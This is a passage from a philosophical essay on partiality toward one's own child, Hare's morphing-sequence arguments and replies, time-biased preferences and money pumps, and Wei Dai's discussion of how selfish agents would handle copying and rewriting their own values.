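Chappell objects that the options may also differ in how good they are for the walker. Someone who leaves a child to drown in front of her will probably feel guilty, and ashamed if others find out. Someone who saves one starving child may feel that consistency requires her to save others, which could require large sacrifices over the years. Leaving Ned in the pond may therefore be worse for the walker than leaving him in the famine, and saving him from the famine may be worse for her than saving him from the pond. If so, preferences 1 and 3 no longer follow from minimal benevolence, because what is better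 for Ned is worse for her.

Hare replies by changing the other effects on her welfare, and Chappell accepts this reply as plausible. Suppose the guilt and the pressure to keep giving would each lower her welfare by 3. We can have her ruin an expensive coat in the pond rescue, which lowers her welfare by 3 more, and let her catch a train worth 3 to her if she walks past. Saving Ned from the pond now gives her −4 and him 8, while leaving him there gives her 0 and him −1. Surely she should still save him. But her own welfare is again the same at both distances, so the cycle returns.

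In *Must One Be an Ogre to Rationally Prefer Aiding the Nearby* (2013), the economist John Weymark raises a more serious objection. He argues that Hare's reasoning is valid only if the near and distant children are the same person. Suppose Ned might be in the pond and a girl called Nina might be in the famine. Saving Nina would help her more than saving Ned would help him, but it wouldn't be better *for Ned*, so minimal benevolence doesn't require the walker to prefer it. Real donors are nearly always choosing between a child abroad and a different child at home.

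Even when the same person is involved, Weymark thinks the arguments apply only in very special circumstances, or if the distance is in time rather than space. In *A puzzle about other-directed time-bias* (2008), Hare argues that we can't be too selective about when we are time-biased on other people's behalf.

### Changing one child into another

To extend his argument to a donor choosing between Ned and Nina, or a mother choosing between Tom and Sam, Hare needs a way to get from one person to another. Many philosophers think it makes sense to burden a person for the sake of a larger benefit to the same person, as a dentist does, but find it dubious to burden one person for the sake of a larger benefit to another. In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) argues that the second kind of trade-off makes sense too.

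Hare relies on the fact that each of us could have been slightly different. Tom could have been a little taller or more patient, or had a different first word, and still have been Tom. Philosophers often take "Tom could have been taller" to mean that some possible world contains a counterpart of Tom, someone very like him, who is taller. That counterpart has counterparts of his own, some of them less like Tom than the first, so with enough small steps we can get from Tom to anybody.

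Hare calls such a series a morphing sequence. Harman (2015), reviewing *The Limits of Kindness*, describes one for a case in which a captain must kill one person to save two others. The same construction fits the river. Imagine 101 possible worlds, numbered from 0 to 100:

| World | The boy who lives | The boy who drowns | The girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | Sam | Ruth drowns |
| 1 | Very like Tom, slightly like Sam | Very like Sam, slightly like Tom | Ruth lives a little longer |
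| 50 | Half like Tom, half like Sam | Half like Sam, half like Tom | Ruth lives to middle age |
| 99 | Very like Sam | Very like Tom | Ruth lives nearly a full life |
| 100 | Sam | Tom | Ruth lives a full life |

Nobody changes into anybody else *within* a world. In world 50, there is a boy who has been half like Tom all his life, and neither Tom nor Sam exists. For simplicity, suppose that the life of the boy who survives is equally good in every world, and that the life of the boy who drowns is equally bad in every world.

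The boy who lives in world 1 is a counterpart of the boy who lives in world 0 and is just as well off. The same is true of the boys who drown. Ruth is better off in world 1. World 1 is therefore better for someone and worse for no one, so a decent person prefers it to world 0. For the same reason, she prefers world 2 to world 1, and so on up to world 100. By transitivity, she prefers world 100 to world 0, so she prefers that Tom drown and the other two live.

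The argument also works without Ruth's extra years. If Sam's life would go slightly better than Tom's, we could build a sequence in which the surviving boy gains a little at each step, and the mother would have to prefer that Sam survived instead of Tom. In general, Hare's premises lead to what he calls anonymous benevolence. Suppose we can pair each person in one outcome with a person in another, so that nobody in the second is worse off than their partner in the first and somebody is better off. A decent and rational person then prefers the second outcome, whoever the people are. This implies that we should save many people rather than a few, and that we should prefer better-off people to exist in place of our own friends and children.

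Anonymous benevolence would also supply what Harsanyi's theorem lacked, a reason to give people equal weight. Suppose the mother's utility is a weighted sum in which Tom has weight w and Sam has weight 1. Tom living with a welfare of 1 is worth w to her, and Sam living instead with a welfare of 1.01 is worth 1.01. Anonymous benevolence requires her to prefer the second outcome, so w must be less than 1.01. This holds for any number above 1, however close, so w can't be more than 1. Comparing a slightly better life for Tom with an ordinary one for Sam shows that w can't be less than 1 either.

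Hare's premises each look harmless, but the mother can violate one of them and still rank the 101 worlds coherently. With her usual weights, world 0 is worth 10 to her and world 100 is worth 2. Suppose her weight on the surviving boy falls evenly from 10 to 1 as he becomes less like Tom, while Ruth's welfare rises evenly from 0 to 1. Each step takes away 0.09 and adds 0.01, so she values each world 0.08 less than the one before. Her preferences are transitive, but they violate minimal benevolence at each of the 100 steps.

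Alternatively, she could give the full weight of ten to any boy similar enough to be a counterpart of Tom. If the last such boy is in world 60, her utility rises from 10 to 10.6 by world 60, drops to 1.61 in world 61, and then rises slowly to 2. She now departs from Hare's premises at only one step. It hardly matters if she can't say exactly which step, because she can still be sure that the boy in world 10 could have been Tom and that the boy in world 90 could not, and prefer world 10 to world 90 for that reason.

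### Attachment to an actual child

Chappell defends a preference of this kind in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011). His example concerns which child exists rather than which child lives. Jack is your beloved disabled son, and a morphing sequence runs from him to Jill, a better-off girl. Baby 1 is slightly better off than Jack and is his counterpart. Baby 2 is better off than Baby 1 and is Baby 1's counterpart, but is too unlike Jack to be his counterpart.

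If Jack is your child, you should prefer the world with Baby 1 to the actual world, because Baby 1 is a better-off version of Jack. Hare thinks you should also prefer Baby 2's world to Baby 1's. Chappell replies that you love Jack, who has no counterpart in Baby 2's world, so you can reasonably prefer the world with some version of him in it. You would have to prefer Baby 2's world if Baby 1 were your actual child, but he isn't. Chappell adds that if Hare were right, minimal decency would commit us to wishing that more perfect people existed in place of those we love, and he doesn't think anyone could establish that so easily.

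Hare answered in the comments under the post. He distinguished two attitudes. A parent *wishfully favors* Baby 1's world if she wishes that it were actual and does not wish that Baby 2's were. She *actively favors* Baby 2's world if the following would be true of her once she stopped believing that Jack's world was actual and believed only that either Baby 1's or Baby 2's was:

- She would be pleased to discover that it was Baby 2's.
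- She would be sad to discover that it was Baby 1's.
- Given the choice, she would bring about Baby 2's.

Hare thinks rational active favoring is transitive, because our reasons to bring about a world do not depend on which world we think might be actual. If the parent actively favors each world over the one before, she must actively favor Jill's world over Jack's and would choose it if she could, but she can still wishfully favor Jack's. Hare says there is nothing wrong with a mother who celebrates little Jack's birthday and is glad she ignored her doctor's advice.

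That concession is sensible, and it makes the conclusion much easier to accept in the case of existing children. It helps less for the mother at the river, who still has to decide whom to save, because Hare's argument is about what people should bring about.

Hare considers whether she could keep favoring the earlier world even after she stopped believing that Jack was her son. He replies that she would then know that she has a child, and that her child is better off if things are one way rather than another, yet not want them to be that way. He thinks this falls short of minimal benevolence toward her own children.

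Chappell found the reply fairly convincing at the time, but he returned to it in *Rationality and the Rooted Amnesiac* (2014). Amy loves her deaf son, Dale, and doesn't wish she'd had Hamish, a happier son who could hear, instead. A demon tells her there is a 50% chance that her memories of Dale are false and her real son is Hamish. Amy can reasonably hope that her memories are true. She is unsure which world is actual, as Hare's test requires, but she still remembers a life with Dale and is attached to him.

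Next suppose that Amy has forgotten everything and knows only that she has either a deaf son called Dale or a slightly better-off son called Hamish. While she still remembered Dale, she came to value the deaf life for itself, and she has kept this preference. Chappell is less sure about this case. Someone who preferred the worse-off child without any such history would seem unreasonable, and Amy's mind may now be exactly like that person's. He tentatively concludes that her preference has become irrational, because she has lost the grounds for it, but that its history excuses her.

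Hare's argument works only if the parent has something like total amnesia, since a parent who keeps her memories also keeps a reason to favor the actual child. But it is hard to see why a parent who remembers should accept the amnesiac's choice, just as the harbor master saw no reason to adopt the ranking of Harsanyi's ignorant chooser.

Transitivity is also less compelling for active favoring than for ordinary preference. When we test whether the parent favors Baby 1's world over Jack's, we imagine her with one belief about which children might exist. When we test Baby 2's world against Baby 1's, we imagine her with a different belief, and her attachments may differ too. The dean cycled the job candidate through three contracts while the candidate's beliefs stayed the same. To cycle the parent in the same way, he would have to change her mind about which child she has before each trade,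 and most people would lose money under those conditions, whatever their values.

### Buttons that nobody presses

Perhaps the parent should keep her beliefs fixed and choose. In *Option-Dependent Preferences* (2011), Chappell imagines four buttons, each of which would bring about the world of one child: Jack, Baby 1, Baby 2 or Jill. Any of the four might come to exist, so we should be concerned for each. For Jack's sake, we prefer Baby 1's world to Jack's. For Baby 1's sake, we prefer Baby 2's world to Baby 1's, and for Baby 2's sake, we prefer Jill's world to Baby 2's. We must therefore press Jill's button.

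Without the two middle buttons, only Jack or Jill can exist, and neither would be better off if we chose Baby 2's world over Baby 1's. This breaks the chain, and Chappell concludes that we may press either button. Real choices are almost always like this. The mother at the river can bring about world 0 or world 100, but not a world where a boy half like Tom survives.

Hare opposes this with a principle he calls the Practical Insignificance of Irrelevant Alternatives. If you would choose Jill's world from a list of options, you should still choose it after someone removes an option you weren't going to choose. The principle is plausible in ordinary life. If a diner ordered fish from a menu of fish, chicken and beef, it would be odd for him to switch to chicken on hearing that the beef had run out. Chappell says the middle buttons are different, because each adds a child who might exist and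 whose interests then count.

Whether this parent can be exploited depends on how she decides which children might exist. Suppose that with only two buttons she would pay more than $20 to have Jack rather than Jill. The dean announces his offers in advance. She may pay $20 to settle on Jack. If she refuses, she may have Jill. If she refuses Jill, she may have Baby 2, and if she refuses Baby 2, she may have Baby 1 or else Jack for free.

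If she looks only at the two outcomes she expects to end up choosing between, she reasons backward as the candidate did. At the end she would take Baby 1 over Jack, so before that she would take Baby 2, and before that Jill. Her first choice is therefore between Jack for $20 and Jill for free, and she pays, although she could have had Jack for free. If she instead counts every child who could still come to exist, all four count from the start, so she keeps her $20 and accepts Jill at the next offer.

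Chappell's view therefore avoids this pump if "candidate" means any child she could still bring about. But then someone who wanted her to have Jill could get his way by adding two buttons that she would never press. Gustafsson would probably object to her as he did to the traveler who cared about the mere availability of other trips, but she can at least say that a button matters because of the child it would create. Whether this reason is good enough depends on what we owe to people who might exist, and the pump can't settle that.

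### "My son" in the middle of the sequence

Some philosophers don't believe in counterparts and think that Tom himself, rather than someone like him, exists in other possible worlds. Chappell's *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011) describes a second version of Hare's argument, addressed to these philosophers. This version adds Janus, who is halfway between Jack and Jill and whose welfare is halfway between theirs. If Jack's world is actual, Janus is a way that Jack could have been, and Jill is somebody else. If Jill's world is actual, the roles of Jack and Jill are reversed.

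A partial parent in Jack's world can say that she must prefer Janus's world, where Jack is better off, but need not prefer Jill's. To close this gap, Hare holds that a rational person's preference between two states of affairs depends only on their qualitative features, those we could describe without picking out any particular individual. Jill's world and Janus's world have the same qualitative features whichever world is actual. A parent in Jill's world must prefer it to Janus's, for Jill's sake, so a parent in Jack's world must also prefer Jill's world to Janus's.

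Hare defends the principle by imagining someone who knows every qualitative fact about two options but can't say which he prefers until he learns which individuals are involved. Hare calls him "loopy" and compares him to the man in Parfit's example who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays.

Chappell replies that there is nothing obviously loopy about caring who suffers, since that is just what partiality is. In his counterexample, the universe has two halves that are exact mirror images until someone tortures one of two matching children, one of whom is yours. "My child is tortured a lot" and "the mirror child is tortured a lot" have the same qualitative features and differ only in whether the victim is yours. You prefer your child to suffer a little rather than a lot. But unless you are already impartial, you might also prefer the mirror child to suffer a lot rather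 than have your own child suffer a little. Together, these preferences violate Hare's principle.

In the mirror universe, the parent's preference is purely indexical. Even with a complete description of the universe, she would not know which child to rescue unless she also knew which half she was in. Perry lacked the same kind of information in his supermarket example. Hare's principle excludes every preference of this kind before the argument begins, so an indexically partial parent has no reason to accept it, even if she accepts the expected-utility axioms.

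Indexical preferences also cause trouble for the original sequence at the river. In world 0 the boy who lives is the mother's son, and in world 100 the boy who drowns is. Whose son each boy is must change somewhere in between. If it changes all at once between worlds 50 and 51, her son lives in world 50 but drowns in world 51, where Ruth gains a few months. Under Hare's pairing, nobody is worse off in world 51, because the boy who lives there is a counterpart of the boy who lives in world 50. But hardly anyone would think a mother who preferred world 50 lacked basic kindness. If the change is gradual instead, she can reduce her concern gradually too, as in the ranking that fell by 0.08 at each step.

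A preference that uses a name can't escape the argument this way, because the name refers to the same thing throughout the sequence. A mother who favors Tom by name has to rely on the point where the boys stop being Tom's counterparts. The Martian who favors humans would need a similar point in a sequence running from a human to a Martian.

### What the rescuer knows

Before introducing morphing, Hare argues for a related conclusion in cases where the agent doesn't know who is who. He needs this conclusion because the worlds in a morphing sequence can differ in what the agent does. In Harman's example, a captain has rescued one of three people, and the other two are stranded on a far island. She can reach them only by killing her passenger and using the body as fuel. The sequence runs from a world where she lets two people die to a world where she kills one. An objector could say that a decent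 person stops preferring the next world as soon as it involves killing.

Hare answers with a version in which the passenger is taped into a gorilla suit and the captain can't tell which of the three people is inside. Killing the passenger, like pushing the lever in the suitcase case, cuts each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and also replaces a slow, painful death with a quick, painless one. Hare says that if the captain cares about these people, she will kill the passenger, and that if she holds back, it is only because she doesn't want to be a killer. He concludes that when everyone's prospects are better in one scenario, a decent person prefers it, regardless of her own part in the deaths.

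Harman suggests naming the person in the suit, which raises the same problem as Mahtani's "the person on the footbridge". Hare's argument doesn't address whether the captain could justify the killing to *that* person.

Even without this objection, the argument works only because the captain doesn't know who is in the suit. Once she sees who it is, neither option is better for everyone, as with the suitcases when Ann was visible on the footbridge. Tom's mother can see from the bank that he is the one on the near side, so she is in the same position as the captain after the suit comes off, and Hare needs the morphing argument to cover her case.

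Another difficulty is that worlds 1 to 99 differ in the choice the agent faces, as well as in which children they contain. In each of them, her choice is different from the one at the river. Harman asks whether you would prefer to cut off Joe's arm because nothing else will save his life, or to lie to Joe and cheat him out of a job he really wants. Joe is better off if you cheat him. Someone who would rather act rightly will choose the amputation, and in a morphing sequence she will stop at the first world in which she acts wrongly. Someone who prefers whatever is better for Joe will choose the lie, but she may then deny that her preferences should guide her actions. She could wish that things had gone better for people and still refuse to do wrong to make that happen.

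Hare thinks that this gap between preference and action is deeply irrational. But a mother who believes that parents have a duty to save their own children needn't accept the gap. She can say that she *prefers* to do her duty, and so prefers world 0. She then cares about her own role in the rescue, which Hare would call self-centered. That criticism may be right about a captain who lets two people die to avoid doing wrong herself, but it is less persuasive about a mother who swims to her son, since she cares mostly about Tom.

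Harman also worries that morphing arguments imply requirements that are too demanding. Hare applies one to a woman with German measles who is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful health problem but a life worth living. If she waits a few months, she will have a different, healthy child. Hare's premises imply that she should wait, and most people would agree. But the premises also imply that a healthy woman should wait if the later child would enjoy some special benefit, and that she would fall short of decency if she didn't. Harman thinks the healthy woman is not required to wait.

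Hare accepts one limit that matters a great deal in the mother's case. Each step in a morphing sequence must leave each person at least as well off as the step before. When we know a lot about two people, their lives may be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, like the reasons on each side once everyone can see who is in which suitcase. If Sam's life is on a par with Tom's, no such sequence can lead from Tom to Sam, because Sam's life would then be at least as good as Tom's. As Harman explains, the passenger on the boat is safe if the captain knows enough about her.

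The mother knows Tom better than anyone, so Hare's own theory may leave her free to save him. That freedom would come from knowing him well, whether or not she loves him, so a biographer who had studied Tom for years without growing fond of him would have it too. It also depends on a gap in how the mother compares lives, much like the gap in her weights when she valued Tom's life at somewhere between five and fifteen strangers' lives. If Gustafsson's argument for completeness extends to comparisons between lives, she has to close the gap. The sequence from Tom to Sam then becomes possible again, and to resist it she would have to say that the boy who lives at the end isn't her son.

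## Preferences tied to "now": a kind of indexical value that can be exploited

Leo, the man who put off his unpleasant job, always cared most about "today", whichever day it was. He has a near bias, meaning he wants good experiences sooner and bad ones later simply because of when they happen. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes this from ordinary caution about the future. A voucher for dinner next year is worth less than dinner tonight partly because the restaurant may close, which is an uncontroversial reason to prefer tonight. Leo would choose dinner tonight even if the voucher were certain to be honored.

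Suppose he values A minutes of massage, D days from now, at A/(1 + D):

| Leo's choice | Shorter massage | Longer massage | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 minutes today: 10/1 = 10 | 15 minutes tomorrow: 15/2 = 7.5 | The shorter |
| In ten days or eleven | 10 minutes in ten days: 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15 minutes in eleven days: 15/12 = 1.25 | The longer |

In ten days, the choice in the bottom row will be between today and tomorrow, and Leo will change his mind about it even though he will have learned nothing new about massages. Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, describes the same pattern in someone who prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but prefers two cookies in eight days to one in seven. Podgorski reports evidence that people's discounting is closer to a formula like Leo's than to a constant rate.

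### A minute lost in two trades

Leo has booked a 20-minute massage on day 10 and another on day 11. Today, on day 0, the masseur offers to take 10 minutes off the first and add 15 to the second. On day 10 he will offer to take 15 minutes off the next day's massage and add 9 to that day's. Leo accepts both offers:

| | Day 10 | Day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Original booking | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
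| After the trade on day 0 | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| After the trade on day 10 | 19 minutes | 20 minutes |

He has lost a minute on day 10 and gained nothing on day 11. On both days when he traded, he preferred the original booking to the one he ended up with, and he could have kept it by refusing both offers.

Knowing what is coming doesn't help him. If he refused the offer on day 0, he would still accept the one on day 10 and end up with 29 minutes and 5 minutes. By his day 0 weights, that is worth about 3.05, while 19 and 20 minutes are worth about 3.39, so he accepts the day 0 offer. Ahmed (2018) uses a similar pair of trades in *Rationality and Future Discounting* and also notes that foresight would not prevent them.

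### Steep discounting without a reversal

Nora is also biased toward the near, but she halves the value of a pleasure for each day she has to wait. She agrees with Leo about today and tomorrow, since 15 minutes tomorrow are worth 7.5 to her. She values 10 minutes in ten days at 10/1,024 and 15 minutes in eleven days at 15/2,048, so she prefers the shorter massage then too. An extra day always halves the value, so her ranking never changes as the massages get closer. She refuses the masseur's first offer and accepts his second, and ends up with 29 minutes and 5 minutes, which is what she wanted all along.

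This is exponential discounting. Podgorski credits the economist Robert Strotz with starting, in 1955, a series of proofs that no other systematic kind of discounting escapes this exploitation. But Nora cares far less about her future than Leo does about his. He gives a pleasure ten days away 1/11 of its full weight, and she gives it less than a thousandth. So Leo is exploitable because his preferences on different days conflict, not because he cares unequally about different days.

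A preference about a particular day is safe for the same reason. Podgorski imagines Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday than with anesthetic on a Monday. This is odd, but he ranks the two operations the same way whatever day it is. His bias against Mondays resembles partiality toward a named person, and the masseur's method would not work on him.

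Time neutralists, including Sidgwick and Rawls, object to Nora and Garfield as well, because they think timing alone is an arbitrary basis for preferring an experience. Greene defends this view and argues that the debate depends on whether we can criticize what a preference is about. Podgorski points out that this objection requires people to justify their preferences rather than make them consistent.

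### Caring less about a less connected self

Perhaps Leo can justify discounting by saying that his later self is less closely related to him. Parfit argued that I have a special reason to care about my future partly because I am psychologically connected to the person I will be then, through memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that last until then. Fewer of these will last thirty years than will last until tomorrow, so I may rationally care less about myself in thirty years. Ahmed considers this roughly the best justification for discounting the future, but argues that it leads to exploitable preferences.

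In Ahmed's example, Alice loses half of her remaining current memories and a fifth of her remaining current character traits each day. She gives memories and traits equal weight, so the proportion of her present connections that survive after T days is ½(0.5)<sup>T</sup> + ½(0.8)<sup>T</sup>. This is 65% after one day, 44.5% after two and about 32% after three. If she cares about her future self in proportion to these connections, a minute of pleasure in two days is worth about 0.68 of a minute tomorrow, while a minute in three days is worth about 0.72 of a minute in two days. Her discount rate falls as she looks further ahead because the connections that break easily go first, leaving mostly durable ones. Ahmed compares her to a lump of polonium and uranium, which decays more slowly once most of the polonium is gone.

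On Monday, Alice values Wednesday's pleasure at 0.68 of Tuesday's. If she discounts in the same way on Tuesday, she then values Wednesday's pleasure at only 0.65 of Tuesday's. A trader can exploit the difference, as the masseur did with Leo.

Parfit also cared about psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections that can link a child to an old woman who remembers nothing of her childhood. If Alice gives some fixed extra weight to any future person who is continuous with her, her discount rate still falls with distance, because the extra weight has the same effect as a connection that never decays.

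Ahmed's argument depends on two main assumptions. One is that different connections decay at different rates. If they all had the same constant chance of breaking each day, Alice would discount exponentially, like Nora. But it is plausible that a trait such as patience usually outlasts the memory of a passing car.

The other assumption, called stationarity, is that Alice is equally patient at all times, so that she discounts a one-day wait by the same amount on Monday as on Tuesday. Without it, she could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient at exactly the right rate. Ahmed replies that it is hard to see why the length of time she has already lived should affect how much she cares about next week. Podgorski answers, following Richard Pettigrew, that if Alice knows she will change less between Monday and Tuesday than between Friday and Saturday, then by her own theory she should discount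 by different amounts on Monday and on Friday, even though the date itself doesn't matter to her. This is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires stationarity, but Alice can still be exploited unless her connections weaken in the very particular pattern that would keep her preferences consistent.

### Preferring pain to be past

Most people also have a future bias, meaning they would rather have their pains behind them and their pleasures ahead. Parfit imagined waking up in a hospital without knowing whether you had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter one tomorrow. Most of us would hope we had the long one yesterday. This bias looks harmless, since nobody can move a pain into the past.

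Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, shows how it can affect what a person does. His patient is risk averse, so she will accept a little more expected pain to narrow the gap between her best and worst outcomes. On Monday she learns that she has an even chance of two courses of surgery, and that she will not remember any operation afterward. A doctor offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday:

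| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Pain on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill on Thursday's pain | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill on Thursday's pain | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

On Monday all the pain is in the future, so the early course is worse, with five hours of pain against three. She takes the first pill, which narrows this gap by an hour but adds one minute to her expected pain. On Wednesday any pain from Tuesday is over, so she hardly counts it. The late course now seems worse because it would leave more pain to come, so she takes the second pill to protect herself against it. Whichever course she is on, she suffers an extra minute of pain without any benefit. A patient who still counted Tuesday's pain in full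 would refuse the second pill, because it widens the gap between the two totals.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* accepts that combining future bias with strong risk aversion is irrational, but that does not establish which of the two a person should give up. Podgorski adapts a case by Christian Tarsney to exploit a future-biased person who is not risk averse. However, the case involves sending instructions back in time, and the version without time travel works only under a disputed theory of choice.

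*Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) gives an argument against future bias that doesn't depend on risk aversion or time travel. Victoria cares one fifth as much about past pleasures and pains as about future ones. She eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Before eating, she would pay $50 for 50 minutes of pleasure, but afterward she thinks the same pleasure is worth only $10. Dougherty argues that she should settle on one price. If that price is a dollar a minute, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and having a minute of pleasure in her past, and between keeping a dollar and having a minute of pleasure in her future. By transitivity, she must be indifferent between the past minute and the future minute, so she can't be future-biased.

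Transitivity alone does not require Victoria to have a single price, since she could keep her two prices and have transitive preferences both before and after dinner. Dougherty argues for a single price because her past, present and future selves are all equally her, and she has to spend one limited sum of money over one life, so she needs a plan she can approve of throughout.

### A daughter near and far

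Caspar Hare (2013) finds in *Time* that he is only sometimes future-biased for other people. His daughter was due to have her wisdom teeth out, either yesterday under a weak anesthetic or today under a stronger one. If he is at her bedside and does not know which, he hopes it was yesterday, although that would have hurt more. If she is at a remote retreat and he won't hear from her for two months, he hopes for the less painful operation today.

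These hopes form a cycle if he doesn't otherwise mind where she is. He prefers the worse pain yesterday nearby to the milder pain today nearby. He is indifferent between the milder pain today nearby and the milder pain today far away. He prefers the milder pain today far away to the worse pain yesterday far away. But he is also indifferent between the worse pain yesterday far away and the worse pain yesterday nearby, which completes the cycle.

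Hare's objection to selective time bias leaves two ways of being consistent. According to Dougherty, Hare prefers being future-biased for people whether they are near or far. A father who does this still cares more about the future than the past, and he can still care more about his daughter than about other patients.

### If reasons depend on who, why not on when?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit drew on the similarity between persons and times to argue against the theory that each person should aim at whatever is best for his or her own life as a whole. When an impartial critic asks a defender of this theory why she should favor herself, she replies that her reasons may depend on who she is. But she also tells Leo that he should care equally about every day of his life. Leo can answer that if reasons may depend on who he is, they may also depend on when he is choosing. Parfit called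 this the appeal to full relativity and thought it put pressure on her to accept both kinds of relativity or neither.

An opponent of partiality could use this comparison in the other direction. If favoring today is incoherent, and favoring oneself is the same kind of attitude, then favoring oneself should be incoherent too. The argument would also count against Tom's mother, who favors her own son over Sam but cares about Tom's welfare next year as much as his welfare today.

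Exploitability gives her a partial answer. "Now" refers to a different day each time Leo uses it, so a trader can deal with him on day 0 and again on day 10, and profit from the conflict between his preferences on those two days. "I" and "my son" keep the same reference throughout a person's life, except in unusual cases such as copying. A trader who returns to Tom's mother after ten days will find her still favoring Tom at the same rate.

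He could profit by trading with Tom's mother and then with Sam's father, who favor different boys. The parents with the wrong medicine both missed an outcome they preferred, and Leo on day 0 and Leo on day 10 lost the original booking in much the same way. But the parents are two people, and neither had to answer for the other's choice. Dougherty's demand for a plan that one person can approve of throughout life applies to Leo but not to a pair of strangers.

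The answer is only partial because Nora's preferences also depend on "now", and the trader can't exploit her. If she asks why she should care today about next week, a defender of self-interest can't answer with a money pump. The defender needs another argument, such as that timing is arbitrary, and an impartial critic may then ask why it isn't equally arbitrary which person someone is.

### Whose mistake is it?

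Leo can also deny that he has made any mistake. On day 0 his preferences were complete and transitive, and he chose what he most wanted given what he would do later. The same was true on day 10. Greene describes a permissive view on which Leo has made no mistake, because his preferences are consistent at each time.

Podgorski reports several arguments in Leo's defense. Brian Hedden holds that rationality concerns the beliefs and desires a person has at the time, and that their past and future attitudes are as far outside that perspective as other people's. Hedden and Isaac Levi add that exploitation shows irrationality only if the agent controls all the relevant choices at a single time. Leo never does. If he did, he would accept the first trade and refuse the second. A woman who cares most about her career at twenty-five and about her family at forty could also lose money by trading one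 for the other and back, but few of us would call her irrational for changing.

This reply is strong, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use Leo's case against the mother. If Leo should answer for both trades because he is one person, he has made a mistake that the two parents haven't. If he should answer only for what he wants at each moment, then his two selves are like the two parents, and neither he nor the parents have made a mistake.

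Podgorski suggests another criticism of Leo, based on his attitudes at a single time. Perhaps anyone who favors the near future today is committed to endorsing the same bias tomorrow, and it is irrational to endorse preferences that would make one exploitable. The woman who changes her priorities escapes this criticism, because at twenty-five she need not endorse what she will want at forty. But it is hard to say what "endorse" means here. If it means wanting to have the same bias later, Leo doesn't endorse it. On day 0 he wants to keep the 35 minutes on day 11, and he knows that his bias on day 10 will make him give up 15 of them.

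So Leo's values are not reflectively stable. If he could rewrite his later self's values on day 0, he would replace "now" with dates, using the weights he has on day 0. His later self would then give day 11 a weight of 11/12 relative to day 10, whatever day it was. He would refuse the masseur's second offer and keep 10 minutes on day 10 and 35 on day 11. But he would still not care equally about every day, because the fixed weights would always favor day 0.

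## Copying, self-modification and the stability of selfish values

Unlike "now", the word "I" normally refers to the same person throughout a speaker's life, but copying can change that. Suppose a clinic scans Vera in her sleep and builds a second woman with an identical body and the same memories. The original wakes in a red room and the duplicate in a blue one. If each says "my comfort matters most", they want different things, as Leo did on different days.

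Computer programs, unlike people, can be copied, and much of the writing on copying and selfish values comes from people interested in AI theory. They ask whether a selfish agent would stay selfish if it could rewrite its own values.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how someone would program selfishness, hoping that the answer will help explain the human kind. He describes three designs:

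1. *Utility fixed by perception.* The agent cares only about what it perceives, like a robot that tries to maximize the reading on its own pleasure gauge. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run.
2. *A fixed description.* The agent cares about the state of the world, and its utility function never changes. When its makers create it, they write a detailed description of the agent into that function. Vera's might refer to "the woman born in Ghent on 3 May with these fingerprints".
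3. *Shrinking concern.* The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

The second design doesn't fit a newborn baby, whose brain contains no detailed description of the baby. Dai thinks humans may have the first or third design, or may have started with one of those and later changed themselves to the second.

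A commenter on the post objected that a brain can point to its owner without describing him. A number that gives a position in one computer's files picks out different data on another computer, but it still picks out the same data if someone moves the whole computer to another room. A pointer like this is good enough for an ordinary life. But if someone copies the whole computer, the number on each machine points to that machine's files, just as each Vera's "I" refers to herself.

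### One unit for me or two for you

Dai gives an example in the comments. An egoist of the first design, here called Vera, is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, Vera wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units, because she expects to wake up as one of the two copies, has no reason to favor either, and prefers 2 units to 1. But the chooser will feel only her own pleasure, so she will take the 1 unit. Vera therefore has a reason to turn herself into a different kind of agent before the copying.

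Now suppose that both copies get the choice:

| | Blue-room Vera takes 1 | Blue-room Vera gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Red-room Vera takes 1** | Red 1, Blue 1 | Red 3, Blue 0 |
| **Red-room Vera gives 2** | Red 0, Blue 3 | Red 2, Blue 2 |

Each copy gets one more unit by taking, whatever the other does, so two selfish copies end up with 1 unit each. The evening before, Vera would rather they had 2 each. She would have an operation that made each copy care about the other as much as about itself, even if it took half a unit from each, because each would end up with 1.5 units instead of 1.

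The two parents with the wrong medicine faced similar payoffs, but they had always been two people, so neither could decide for both. Vera can decide for both copies the evening before, and by her own standards she does worse if she keeps her values unchanged.

The copies might cooperate without an operation. Since they are identical, each could decide to give, reasoning that the other will do the same. This reasoning doesn't help in Dai's original case, where the chooser knows that the other copy has no choice to make.

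Vera might deny that her values change overnight. She could say that she has only ever cared about the one person she will turn out to be, and that in the red room she finds out who that is. It is hard to see what fact she would learn there, because both women will remember this evening equally well. But even if she is right, she has a reason to pay. If she has an even chance of being either woman, she can expect 1 unit if both take and 2 if both give.

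Some selfish agents have no reason to change their values. Suppose that, the evening before, Vera cares only about the original woman. Then she wants the outcome in the top right corner of the table, where the original takes, the duplicate gives, and the original gets 3 units. If both copies have this preference, the duplicate will give willingly, and neither will want to rewrite herself. A commenter on a later post by Dai suggested favoring the original in this way. The reply was that "the original" is not always well defined, and it wouldn't be if the clinic built two new bodies and put half of Vera's cells in each.

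So Vera's values can survive copying if she describes the people she cares about in terms that both copies will understand the same way. She can pick both women, only the original, or everybody.

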